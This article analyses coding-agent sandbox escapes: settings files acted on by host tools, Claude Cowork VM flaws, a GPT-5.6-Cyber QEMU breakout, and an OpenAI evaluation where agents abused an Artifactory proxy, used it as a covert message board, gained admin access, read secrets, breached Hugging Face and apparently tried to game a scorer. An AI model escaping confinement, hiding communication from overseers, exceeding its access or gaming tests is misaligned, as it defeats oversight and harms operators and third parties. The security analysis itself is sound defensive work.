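Besides source code, a project folder holds settings that control how editors and other tools build, test and open the project. Some of these settings name programs to run. Developers have long assumed that people write the settings and other people review them. A coding agent can change them during a normal task, and its sandbox usually lets it write anywhere in the project.

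Such a file can carry instructions to a program outside the sandbox. The agent writes it while confined, and the sandbox correctly permits the write. Minutes or days later, an editor or another tool opens the project, reads the file and does what it specifies with the user's full privileges. The agent doesn't need a connection to that program and may no longer be running when it acts. A log of the sandbox's decisions would show one permitted write and no attempt to escape.

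Pillar found that an agent could get its own code to run outside the sandbox without the user running the project's code. A Python project can include its own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension looked for interpreters when it examined a project and ran the ones it found. Because the extension was outside the sandbox, an interpreter that the agent had altered ran there too.

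The Git finding involved a settings location that Cursor's developers had not allowed for. Git normally keeps its settings in a folder with a standard name, which Cursor's sandbox protected by path. But Git can also keep them elsewhere, and Cursor's Git extension would still act on them.

*The Hook Was Already in the Workspace* (Cohen, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor that came from its compatibility with Claude Code. Claude Code lets users define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Cursor also read hook settings in Claude Code's format, so an agent in Cursor could write a settings file and have Cursor run its commands outside the sandbox. The advisory rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10. To prevent this kind of escape, sandbox designers need to know every configuration format their product accepts, including those that other companies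 created and may extend.

Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions for the agent. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw, and notes that trusting such a project is an everyday risk for people who use these tools.

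A sandbox for a coding agent exists largely to limit the damage after hidden instructions have succeeded. Google is right that the attack has several steps and that any of them could fail. If Google lowers the severity of an escape because the attacker must first manipulate the agent, however, it assumes that the sandbox will rarely be needed. Chromium's security team assumes that the sandbox around a renderer will be needed.

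### Settings that take effect in the next session

Three months before Pillar's series, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, another security company, described a closely related problem, "Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape", in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. In their cases, the program that acts on the file is the coding agent's own software. It reads its settings when it starts, before any sandbox is in place, and those settings can name commands to run or turn the sandbox off. If sandboxed code can write the settings, it can control what happens outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts.

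Like Chromium's broker, the coding agents fixed their policy before the confined program started, but they stored part of it where that program could rewrite it for the next session.

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox made a project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have this file, so code in the sandbox could create it, and Claude Code would load it the next time the user opened the project. As with the empty allowlist in Anthropic's network sandbox, when the expected data was missing, the code left out a protection that the user still needed.

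Anthropic received the report on January 5, 2026, and fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2 sixteen days later. It also paid a reward and issued a CVE identifier with a score of 7.7.

Gemini CLI had a broader version of the problem. When it ran its sandbox in a container, it gave the container write access to the user's main settings folder. Those settings apply to every project, so a change made during one task could affect all later ones. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which sandboxed code could steal without waiting for another session. Kalendarov and colleagues published on April 7, when 90 days had passed without a fix or a decision from Google.

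OpenAI closed a similar report about Codex CLI as informational, saying that prompt injection was outside the scope of its reward program and that changes to Codex's settings required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that prompt injection was only one way to deliver the attack. They also said that Codex did not ask for approval if the project had no settings folder yet. OpenAI did not respond to this rebuttal.

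OpenAI's later documentation does not settle the narrow technical point. OpenAI says that Codex's settings folder is read-only "when it exists as a directory", the condition that Kalendarov and colleagues had criticized. It describes stronger protection for Git's data, covering both the usual folder and a file that points to another location. OpenAI's other argument, about scope, is weaker. A reward program can reasonably exclude reports that a model follows bad instructions, but the sandbox is supposed to contain a model that does.

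Cymulate sells simulated attacks for testing a company's defences, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings, as Pillar does. But between them, the two teams found the same pattern in products from four companies, and Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI each fixed at least one of the reported flaws. The pattern is unlikely to be due to one company's carelessness.

### Whether these programs are brokers

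Docker's daemon fits the broad definition of a broker, although the sandbox's designers did not choose it for that role. An agent's launcher, which reads settings and starts the sandbox, also qualifies because it supervises the confined process much as Chromium's browser process does.

Editor extensions and version-control tools are harder to classify as brokers. They resemble brokers in that they use the user's authority to carry out instructions the agent wrote, which is how a confused deputy fails. But they don't serve the sandbox, and they have no channel for receiving requests. Their developers had no reason to treat a settings file as a message from an untrusted sender.

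These programs also have little means of identifying who wrote the files they read. On a typical developer's machine, the agent runs under the user's own account, so the operating system records the user as the owner of any file the agent writes. A settings file written by the agent looks the same as one the user typed. An ordinary file therefore lacks the reliable proof of origin that complete mediation needs.

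The number of escapes that count as broker failures depends on how "broker" is defined. If every program that reads a project file is a broker, nearly all of Pillar's findings are broker failures, but so is almost any escape that doesn't go through the kernel. The claim that escapes cluster at the broker is then close to true by definition. Under a narrower definition, in which a broker must accept requests directly, only the Docker finding clearly qualifies. It seems more useful to reserve "broker" for programs that receive requests, and to describe all the programs that read project files as part of the sandbox's trusted computing base, because the sandbox's guarantee fails if they mishandle the agent's files.

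Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that if an agent can write the future inputs of other systems, "it was never sandboxed in the first place". Writing such inputs is a coding agent's job. The user will eventually run the agent's code, often with more privilege than the agent had, and no sandbox can prevent that code from being harmful. The escapes in the series are worse because the user never decides to run the code. Developers who run a new program know that something is about to execute and can read it first, but they usually expect nothing to run when they open a folder in an editor.

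### Protecting the files that host programs run

The most common defence is to make executable configuration read-only to the agent. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Cursor now always protects its own main settings, Claude Code's settings, the folder that holds editor tasks, and the parts of Git's data that can cause commands to run. Users cannot switch this protection off in the sandbox's configuration file. The code editor Zed protects Git's data even when the user gives an agent otherwise unrestricted write access to files.

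Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting a location whether or not anything is there, for example by creating an empty placeholder. This avoids the mistake Claude Code made with its missing settings file. However, the agent then can't help with legitimate changes, such as adding a build task, unless the user steps in.

The larger weakness is that protected paths are a denylist, so they cover only the files that somebody identified as dangerous. Pillar's findings include a Git folder in an unexpected place and an interpreter that didn't look like configuration. OpenAI advises users to treat scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shared folders as sensitive too, because later tools may run their contents outside the sandbox. A coding agent wouldn't be useful if all of those were read-only.

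Some writable files contain instructions for agents rather than for ordinary programs. Cursor lets the agent write to its folders for rules, commands and skills, although text placed there could influence a later session. Docker similarly warns that if users give its virtual machine sandboxes write access to a shared store of skills, an agent in one sandbox can modify instructions or scripts that an agent in another later uses. These changes reach the second sandbox without passing through the host's programs.

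Another approach is to ask the user before a program outside the sandbox acts on a changed file. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or modifies something that the host will run automatically. Kalendarov and colleagues suggest either asking the user before running hooks from a newly detected settings file or rejecting any settings that appeared during a sandboxed session. Anthropic's finding that users approve most prompts is a reason for caution. But changes to automation should be much rarer than ordinary commands, so users might give these prompts more attention.

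Such prompts work only if the host program can tell which files the agent changed, so Cohen and colleagues want products to record whether each file came from the user, the project or the agent. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox already does part of this through integrity levels, which also confine Chrome's renderers. Files the sandbox creates or modifies keep their low integrity level after the session ends, which Google lists as a side effect. An editor could treat that level as a warning sign, but it would have to check for it before running anything.

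Cohen and colleagues also suggest applying the agent's own restrictions to the helper programs that run its files. If Cursor's Python extension had started the altered interpreter inside the sandbox, the interpreter could have done no more than the agent itself. This approach handles unfamiliar file types better than a list of paths, because nobody has to predict which files will turn out to be executable. But it requires changes to many extensions and tools, most of which the sandbox's developers don't control.

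Users who don't want to wait for those changes can run the whole agent in its own container or virtual machine, with few shared folders, as Kalendarov and colleagues recommend. Protection is strongest if the agent works on a separate copy of the project. The user can then inspect the changes before bringing them back to a computer where editors and extensions will act on them.

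## Host services behind virtual machines: Claude Cowork and QEMU

An agent in a virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, unlike an agent in an ordinary sandbox. The VM runs a complete second operating system, the guest, whose kernel handles the agent's system calls. The processor isolates the guest's memory from that of the real computer, the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel takes over the guest but is still inside the VM.

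A VM also needs privileged services on the host. A host program imitates the guest's disk and network card. When the guest sends data to its network card, that program interprets the bytes and sends them over the host's real connection. Other host components may share folders with the guest, or start the VM and pass commands to it. All of these are brokers in the broad sense.

Linux often splits the work of running a virtual machine between KVM and QEMU. KVM is the part of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest and manage its memory. QEMU is an ordinary program that emulates the devices. A guest that escapes through a flaw in QEMU has exploited a broker, while one that escapes through a flaw in KVM has exploited the host's kernel directly.

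### How Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Many of its users could not judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Cowork's VM has its own Linux kernel and runs on the virtualization software that comes with macOS and Windows. Users choose which folders to share with the VM. Cowork can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store.

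In Cowork's first version, the agent ran inside the VM, and no process outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program to the host and left only shell commands and generated code in the VM. The company judged that this had "minimal security impact", because the VM still confines the code.

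The change gave the host more to do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's main program reads and writes files in the user's connected folders, and the application's permission checks limit what it can reach. Local connectors, which give the agent extra tools, also run on the host. Cowork refuses to run commands if the VM is unavailable, whereas Claude Code by default runs them unsandboxed if its sandbox is unavailable.

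Cowork has leaked data without a breach of the VM. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's servers with an attacker's access key. The network filter allowed the connection because Cowork needs those servers, and the files ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the VM's own token. It put the proxy inside the VM because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

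A control inside the VM is weaker if an attacker becomes root in the guest. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM and says that only two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work after such an attack.

### SharedRoot: the whole Mac behind one guest account

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's VM could access the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". On July 23, the company Accomplish AI published a finding called SharedRoot, which showed that this was true only for ordinary accounts inside the VM.

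The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork on macOS gave the VM a writable connection to the host's file system. Only root in the guest was supposed to use this connection, and sandboxed commands ran under an ordinary account. The researchers used a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, rated nearly 8 out of 10 for severity, to gain root from that account. As root, the agent could reach anything that the logged-in Mac user could. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI said the attack required a new session, one connected folder and a short message.

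The flaw in the guest's kernel exposed the Mac when it should have affected only the guest. This happened because the host shared far more than the agent needed and relied on the guest's kernel to hide the rest. Nobody has reported an error in the host's file-sharing software, which shared what Anthropic had configured it to share. SharedRoot is therefore best described as an overly broad policy at the broker. If the host had shared only the folders the user picked, an attacker with root in the guest could have reached little else.

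This fits a pattern Anthropic had described two months earlier. Across its products, standard components such as hypervisors (the software that runs VMs) had been dependable, while the parts Anthropic added around them had failed.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were exposed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative", and people who kept using local sessions were still exposed when the finding came out. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the kernel flaw had a fix by mid-June and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem by running Cowork in the cloud by default. The kernel fix closes one way of becoming root, but another such flaw would have the same consequences for any VM that still has the broad file connection.

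Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier version of the current page, described both the agent and the VM as running on the user's device. Anthropic now runs new sessions on its own servers, except for existing desktop installations that still use local sessions. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally. The current overview lists no change to how a local VM shares files, so it is unclear whether the remaining local users have any protection beyond the kernel fix.

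A cloud session has no connection to the user's disk by default. All its traffic goes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and that sandboxed code cannot reconfigure, whereas the local VM enforces its own network filter. If the agent needs a local file, the Claude desktop app fetches it after checking that the user has connected the folder and permitted the action. The app thus acts as the broker for the user's computer, and it gives narrower access than a shared file system because it handles each request separately. However, any file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers.

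### A Windows service that trusted its caller

Another security company, Armadin, had found a different problem in Cowork on Windows, where a Windows service starts the VM and passes commands to it. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the service accepted requests only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin got its own code loaded into one of these signed programs, so the service accepted its requests.

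The service fell short of complete mediation because it checked only the source of each request, not what the request asked for, and hostile code could pass that check. A caller could choose to run a command as root inside the VM, or replace the list of permitted domains and so remove the network restrictions. The service also relied on each caller to stay within its own session.

Armadin's attack ran in the opposite direction from SharedRoot, starting on the Windows host and ending with root access inside the VM. Armadin broke out of the inner restrictions that confine each Cowork session but did not use the VM to gain control of the host, although SiliconANGLE's headline calls the result a full sandbox escape.

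Armadin reported the flaws on March 20, 2026. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the flaws did not qualify as a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. This objection is reasonable in the Windows case, because someone who can run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without Cowork.

An attacker with root in Cowork's VM and unrestricted network access could still work there largely unobserved, because the endpoint detection software that companies install to watch for suspicious programs cannot see inside the VM. Anthropic acknowledges this and offers administrators event logs, which are not the same as live monitoring. Armadin, which is developing software that simulates attacks, recommends that organizations uninstall the Claude desktop app if they do not need Cowork.

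One reply to Anthropic is that an agent's sandbox exists to contain code already running on the user's machine. This doesn't apply to the Windows finding, where the hostile code started outside the sandbox, but it applies fully to SharedRoot, where the code started inside the VM, as any command from a manipulated agent would. Anthropic's account of Cowork says that the VM protects against Claude behaving "in a misaligned manner" at some point. By that standard, a route from the VM to the user's whole account is a failure of the product's main safeguard, regardless of how the report was classified.

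### GPT-5.6-Cyber against a QEMU machine

Cowork's flaws were in what Anthropic had built around the hypervisor. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tested the virtualization software itself. He had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, through a joint project between OpenAI and Trail of Bits to strengthen open-source software. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes how he asked an agent based on the model to break out of the kind of VM he normally uses as a sandbox and read a file on the host.

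The VM ran under QEMU and KVM on his development computer, with Debian 12, a Linux distribution. The agent could do anything inside the VM. It could also download source code and research papers, and it kept a log of what it found.

Dinaburg ran the agent on the host and gave it a connection into the VM, because he expected failed attempts to crash the VM. The VM therefore never contained the agent, and the experiment tested whether code the agent ran inside the VM could escape. The agent could cheat in this setup, but Dinaburg accepted the risk because he could check the final attack for cheating and had nothing important on the machine.

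He gave the agent little guidance. He mainly restarted the host by hand when it locked up. After each success, he updated the software and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | Flaws the agent used | Where they were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel missing recent fixes | One publicly known flaw | Host kernel | Host locked up |
| Updated with Debian's latest packages | One known flaw and one fixed bug that nobody had labeled a security problem | QEMU's networking library | Escape |
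| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source | Three zero-days and one flaw whose fix had not reached Debian | QEMU, its networking library and KVM | Escape |

Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the attack on the outdated kernel never finished. About an hour into the test, the agent tried an attack it had written itself because no public one existed, and the host froze. Dinaburg has "no doubt" that the attack would have worked after more revision. He may be right, but a frozen host is a weaker result than a successful escape, and an operator would probably notice the freeze.

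The attack on the updated host succeeded because Debian 12 had not received every fix for its networking library. Debian 12 is an older release that favors stability, so its maintainers copy selected security fixes into it instead of adopting new versions. The library still had a known vulnerability and a second bug, which its developers had fixed upstream without assigning a CVE identifier. The agent found both and combined them to read and change memory on the host. Dinaburg had not known that his VM used this library.

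For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU from the newest source with only the features he needed. The agent worked for about twelve hours. It attacked a printing service on the host that had a known flaw and was reachable over the network, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what individual programs can do, stopped the attack. It also tried to exploit flaws in the processor, since Dinaburg had switched off the usual protections against them, but found the method too unreliable. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries until it had enough new flaws to escape.

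One of these was in a QEMU feature that almost nobody needs any more. According to a reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 required the feature and that it should be retired. Dinaburg's minimal build still included it. Leaving out unneeded features reduces a broker's attack surface only if whoever builds it knows which features are unneeded.

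### Which failures involved a broker

Only the escape from the updated host was purely a broker failure. The agent escaped through memory errors in the networking library, which sends the guest's traffic out through the host, much as a browser process makes network requests for a renderer. The attack on the outdated kernel did not involve a broker.

The final escape used flaws in both the broker and the kernel, so counting it as a failure of only one would be misleading. According to CyberInsider, it used one flaw in QEMU's device emulation, one in the networking library, and two in how KVM manages the guest's memory. The agent also found flaws in QEMU and the library that it did not need.

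The results do not show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, because Dinaburg tested only one computer, with an old Linux release. An agent confined to the VM from the start would have lost its work when the VM crashed, and might have learned less about the host. A reader of Schneier's blog doubted that the agent would have done so well without outside research material. That doubt is reasonable for the attacks on known flaws, which depended on finding recent fixes. But with any network access, which coding agents usually need, the agent could have brought much of the relevant source code into the VM.

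Dinaburg concludes that operators can no longer rely on a VM alone to contain a highly capable agent. The evidence supports this for general-purpose VMs and agents as skilled at attacking software as this one. VMs are still useful, though. The agent needed many hours and several flaws to escape a QEMU machine, while the coding agents in Pillar's tests could escape ordinary sandboxes by writing a settings file.

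### Firecracker and gVisor

Some sandbox designers reduce the number of host services that a guest can reach. Amazon developed Firecracker to run customers' code in large numbers of small VMs. Like QEMU, it relies on KVM, but it emulates only a handful of devices, including a network card, a disk and a simple text console, and no graphics card or USB ports. It is written in Rust. The Firecracker process is the broker in this design, and a second program that comes with it restricts that process before the guest starts. An attacker who took over the broker would still be confined by those restrictions.

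Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. In a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, he says the agent locked up the host through Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but could not escape. He thinks it might have escaped with more time. The result is consistent with Firecracker's small broker having removed one route of attack while leaving open the one through KVM, which its guests still depend on. But a single failed attempt shows only that Firecracker was harder to escape than QEMU on that machine.

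Google's gVisor instead puts a second kernel, written in the memory-safe language Go, between a program and the host's kernel. It runs as an ordinary restricted process and handles the program's system calls itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host. A separate helper process gives it access to permitted files. An attacker has to take over gVisor's kernel before attacking the host's, and then has fewer host calls to exploit. The extra layer slows some programs down, and software that relies on unusual Linux features may not run.

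Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers to run code for the claude.ai chat service, and said in May that gVisor had been dependable there. Each session has its own temporary files and no access to the user's computer, so the service doesn't need most of the host components that Cowork needed.

Neither design would have prevented a mistake like SharedRoot. Firecracker's developers left out host folder sharing, so a team that needed it would have to add its own file service, and gVisor's helper process serves whatever folders its operator selects. A smaller broker written in a safer language has fewer memory errors, but someone still has to decide what it may hand over.

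## The package proxy in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation incident

OpenAI made a mistake with network access much like the one Anthropic made with file sharing in Cowork. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through an internal server for software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes months of misuse of a single broker, in more detail than companies usually publish. But it is OpenAI's account of its own failure, and outside researchers have examined only part of the evidence.

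### A package server instead of the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without safeguards it uses in production: standing instructions, automatic review, and classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with those safeguards in place. Others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and these agents did most of the damage.

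Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet connection. Many tasks required software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory could fetch it from a public registry, pass it on and keep a copy for the next request. Many workloads used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. OpenAI could also give a workload limited access to web pages through a separate service, WebCache.

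This design let OpenAI block outside connections from every container while still allowing agents to install packages. Agents dealt only with a server that OpenAI owned, which seemed safer than putting a public registry on an allowlist. Stored copies also made package installation more reliable. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" because it allowed the tests network access only to install packages through this server.

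But Artifactory itself needed internet access to fetch packages. The agents' isolation therefore depended on Artifactory using that access only for packages, no matter what an agent requested.

### From a stray file to administrator access

Agents began testing that limit during training, two months before the incident. On May 8, a training task required an agent to use files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. The attempt on Artifactory failed, but the agent wrote a file there in the process.

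On May 12, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. The next day, agents that found such notes began adding their own. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the shared credential let them write to the server, so they could exchange messages without exploiting a flaw.

By May 26, agents had successfully used request forgery, partly with information from the message board, and had indirect access to the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed. An agent had first written a file to Artifactory about five weeks earlier, on April 20, according to OpenAI's list of key events.

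*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to the timeline, OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11. That model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages earlier models had left there.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory checked login tokens, which prove what a program may do. Artifactory failed to verify a signature properly and issued a valid administrator token to an agent with ordinary access. The agents created administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands with the server's own privileges. This gave them control of the broker, which they had tricked into making requests for them in May.

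On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found the unauthorized administrator and the plugins only when they investigated the outage.

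OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it on July 5 and 6. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the token flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

These were sensible repairs to the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the agents still had access to a server that could reach the internet. Three early attempts to contact outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Then, just after midnight UTC on July 8, when the server had been online for less than two days, an agent reached Chromium's public bug tracker.

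### Refused at the firewall, then out through Artifactory

On July 9, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access to the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same later that night. OpenAI does not explain how either agent gained access. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around these controls by exploiting flaws in Artifactory.

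The same agent tried to reach the internet both directly and through the proxy on the same night, which makes the incident unusually clear evidence of the proxy's role. The agent had already defeated one layer of isolation and controlled the machine around its container, but it still could not connect directly. The network controls worked as intended, but they had to let the agent reach Artifactory and let Artifactory reach the internet. The agent combined these two permitted connections into a single route out, using Artifactory as a confused deputy.

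The agent probably did not need root access for this, whereas an attacker in SharedRoot first had to become root in the guest. At OpenAI, an agent with only the access needed to install packages could already send requests to the weak component. Other agents had reached the internet the day before, and OpenAI does not suggest that they had taken over their virtual machines first.

Artifactory is essential to the escape in both of OpenAI's accounts, but they differ slightly on the route. The July 21 disclosure described agents exploiting the proxy and then moving between machines until they "reached a node with Internet access". The later technical report instead calls flaws in Artifactory the agents' "principal egress path", and describes the July 9 agent getting out by exploiting Artifactory directly. The later account is probably more accurate, since it followed a longer investigation.

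Another attack that began on July 9 targeted Artifactory's stored files. Artifactory interpreted one request in two ways, much as Claude Code's proxy had done with malformed hostnames. As a result, it fetched a container image (a packaged program ready to run) from an account the agents were using and stored it under the name of a trusted image. The agents wanted their assigned target machine to run the image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

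On July 19, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, agents also used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container that held Artifactory and take over the machine it ran on. This broke the isolation around the broker, which the agents had already entered. In a separate run the same day, agents used forged administrator tokens to get into Artifactory, moved on to OpenAI's cloud systems, and created network entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud that day, more than an hour before the kernel attack succeeded. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

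### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Once online, agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked into a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

On July 11, agents uploaded specially made datasets to Hugging Face. Its servers process datasets automatically, and flaws in that process first revealed secrets and later let the agents run commands. The servers shared a weakness with Artifactory, which also handled untrusted input while holding valuable privileges. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the servers, gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

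Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through security alerts, but did not yet know which model was behind it. The company found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

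Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its commercial models.

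OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the stored secrets and used the kernel flaw.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The two companies therefore realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller explanation,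 which it published on August 26.

### An outside review of the agents' behavior

On the same day, the AI evaluation organization METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

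Roughly 1,200 agents used that board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part, but the activity was far too widespread to blame on one faulty run.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. Either way, the test gave agents a reason to explore. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. An agent that cannot finish its task but has plenty of time may examine everything within reach, and Artifactory was one of the few things these agents could reach.

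METR's review mostly covers July 7 to 13, so it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier misuse, the kernel flaw or the company's response. METR's researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR says that nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where its review notes otherwise.

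### Faults in the design

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the incident shows an old security mistake more than a new AI capability. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Horatau calls this "just bad design" and points out that browser makers assume their sandboxes will eventually fail.

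This criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but ExploitGym was meant to measure how well models can exploit software. Anyone running such a test should expect attacks on a broker that serves the agents. Horatau goes too far in suggesting that OpenAI made no allowance for a compromised sandbox, since OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent with root access on July 9. OpenAI had more than one layer of defence, but every layer had an exception for Artifactory.

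Artifactory was also a poor choice for a security boundary. It is a large product that handles many package formats, each with its own code for reading files and contacting registries. It also supports administrator-installed plugins and has accounts, tokens and stored data. OpenSSH's monitor, by comparison, accepts only a few types of request. An agent needs very few of Artifactory's features to install a package, but the rest were still open to attack.

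The shared credential made rules harder to enforce because a login used by many workloads cannot show which agent sent a request or support different permissions for different tasks. This worked against OpenAI's goal of making each model's network activity traceable. Removing the credential in July helped less than OpenAI must have hoped, because by July 9 agents had found a way to get access tokens from Artifactory without logging in.

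Another fault was that separate runs could write to the same storage, which was harder to fix than the credential. After the rebuild, agents with only the minimal permissions for installing packages created a new message board by putting messages in folder names. METR's researchers understood that JFrog had not designed Artifactory to isolate users. Agents could also detect each other without sending messages, because the cache showed what others had fetched. Preventing that would require a separate cache for each run, or at least one that hides other runs' activity.

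The shared storage also let agents use one break-in to carry out another. On July 13, agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the key in the cache, along with code that earlier agents had left there, and used both to gain administrator access again.

Artifactory's most basic problem as a boundary was that it contacted outside servers at an agent's request. An operator can instead fill a package server with approved packages in advance and disconnect it from the internet. Agents then can't install packages the operator didn't anticipate, which would be a serious limitation in everyday programming. But ExploitGym has a fixed set of tasks, so OpenAI could probably have worked out beforehand most of what the tasks required.

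Alerts did not lead OpenAI to stop the tests permanently. Staff saw signs of misuse in late May, responders linked the scanning to ExploitGym on June 27, and on July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls refused a connection from an agent with root access. Such an attempt is strong evidence that a sandbox has failed, but OpenAI describes no alert.

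OpenAI says a monitoring system it now runs, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. An earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the on-call staff had a warning but let the test continue.

### JFrog's fixes

JFrog published its first group of security notices on July 27, three weeks after OpenAI reported the token flaw. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a post about its work with OpenAI, JFrog argued that rapid fixes are essential now that AI models can find zero-days. JFrog had already protected its cloud service, but customers who ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install updates.

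For four kinds of flaw, the table compares what the agents gained with the severity ratings in JFrog's notices. OpenAI links only the stored-file flaw to a specific notice. The other ratings come from notices that match OpenAI's descriptions of the flaws.

| Class of flaw | When agents used it | What they gained | JFrog's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request forgery | May 26, and again from July 9 | Internet access | Medium for all four such flaws in the July 27 notices |
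| Faulty check of a token's signature | June 26 | Administrator access | High |
| One request interpreted in two ways | From July 9 | An untrusted image stored under a trusted name | Medium |
| Unsafe unpacking of package data | July 13 | Control of Artifactory and its signing key | High |

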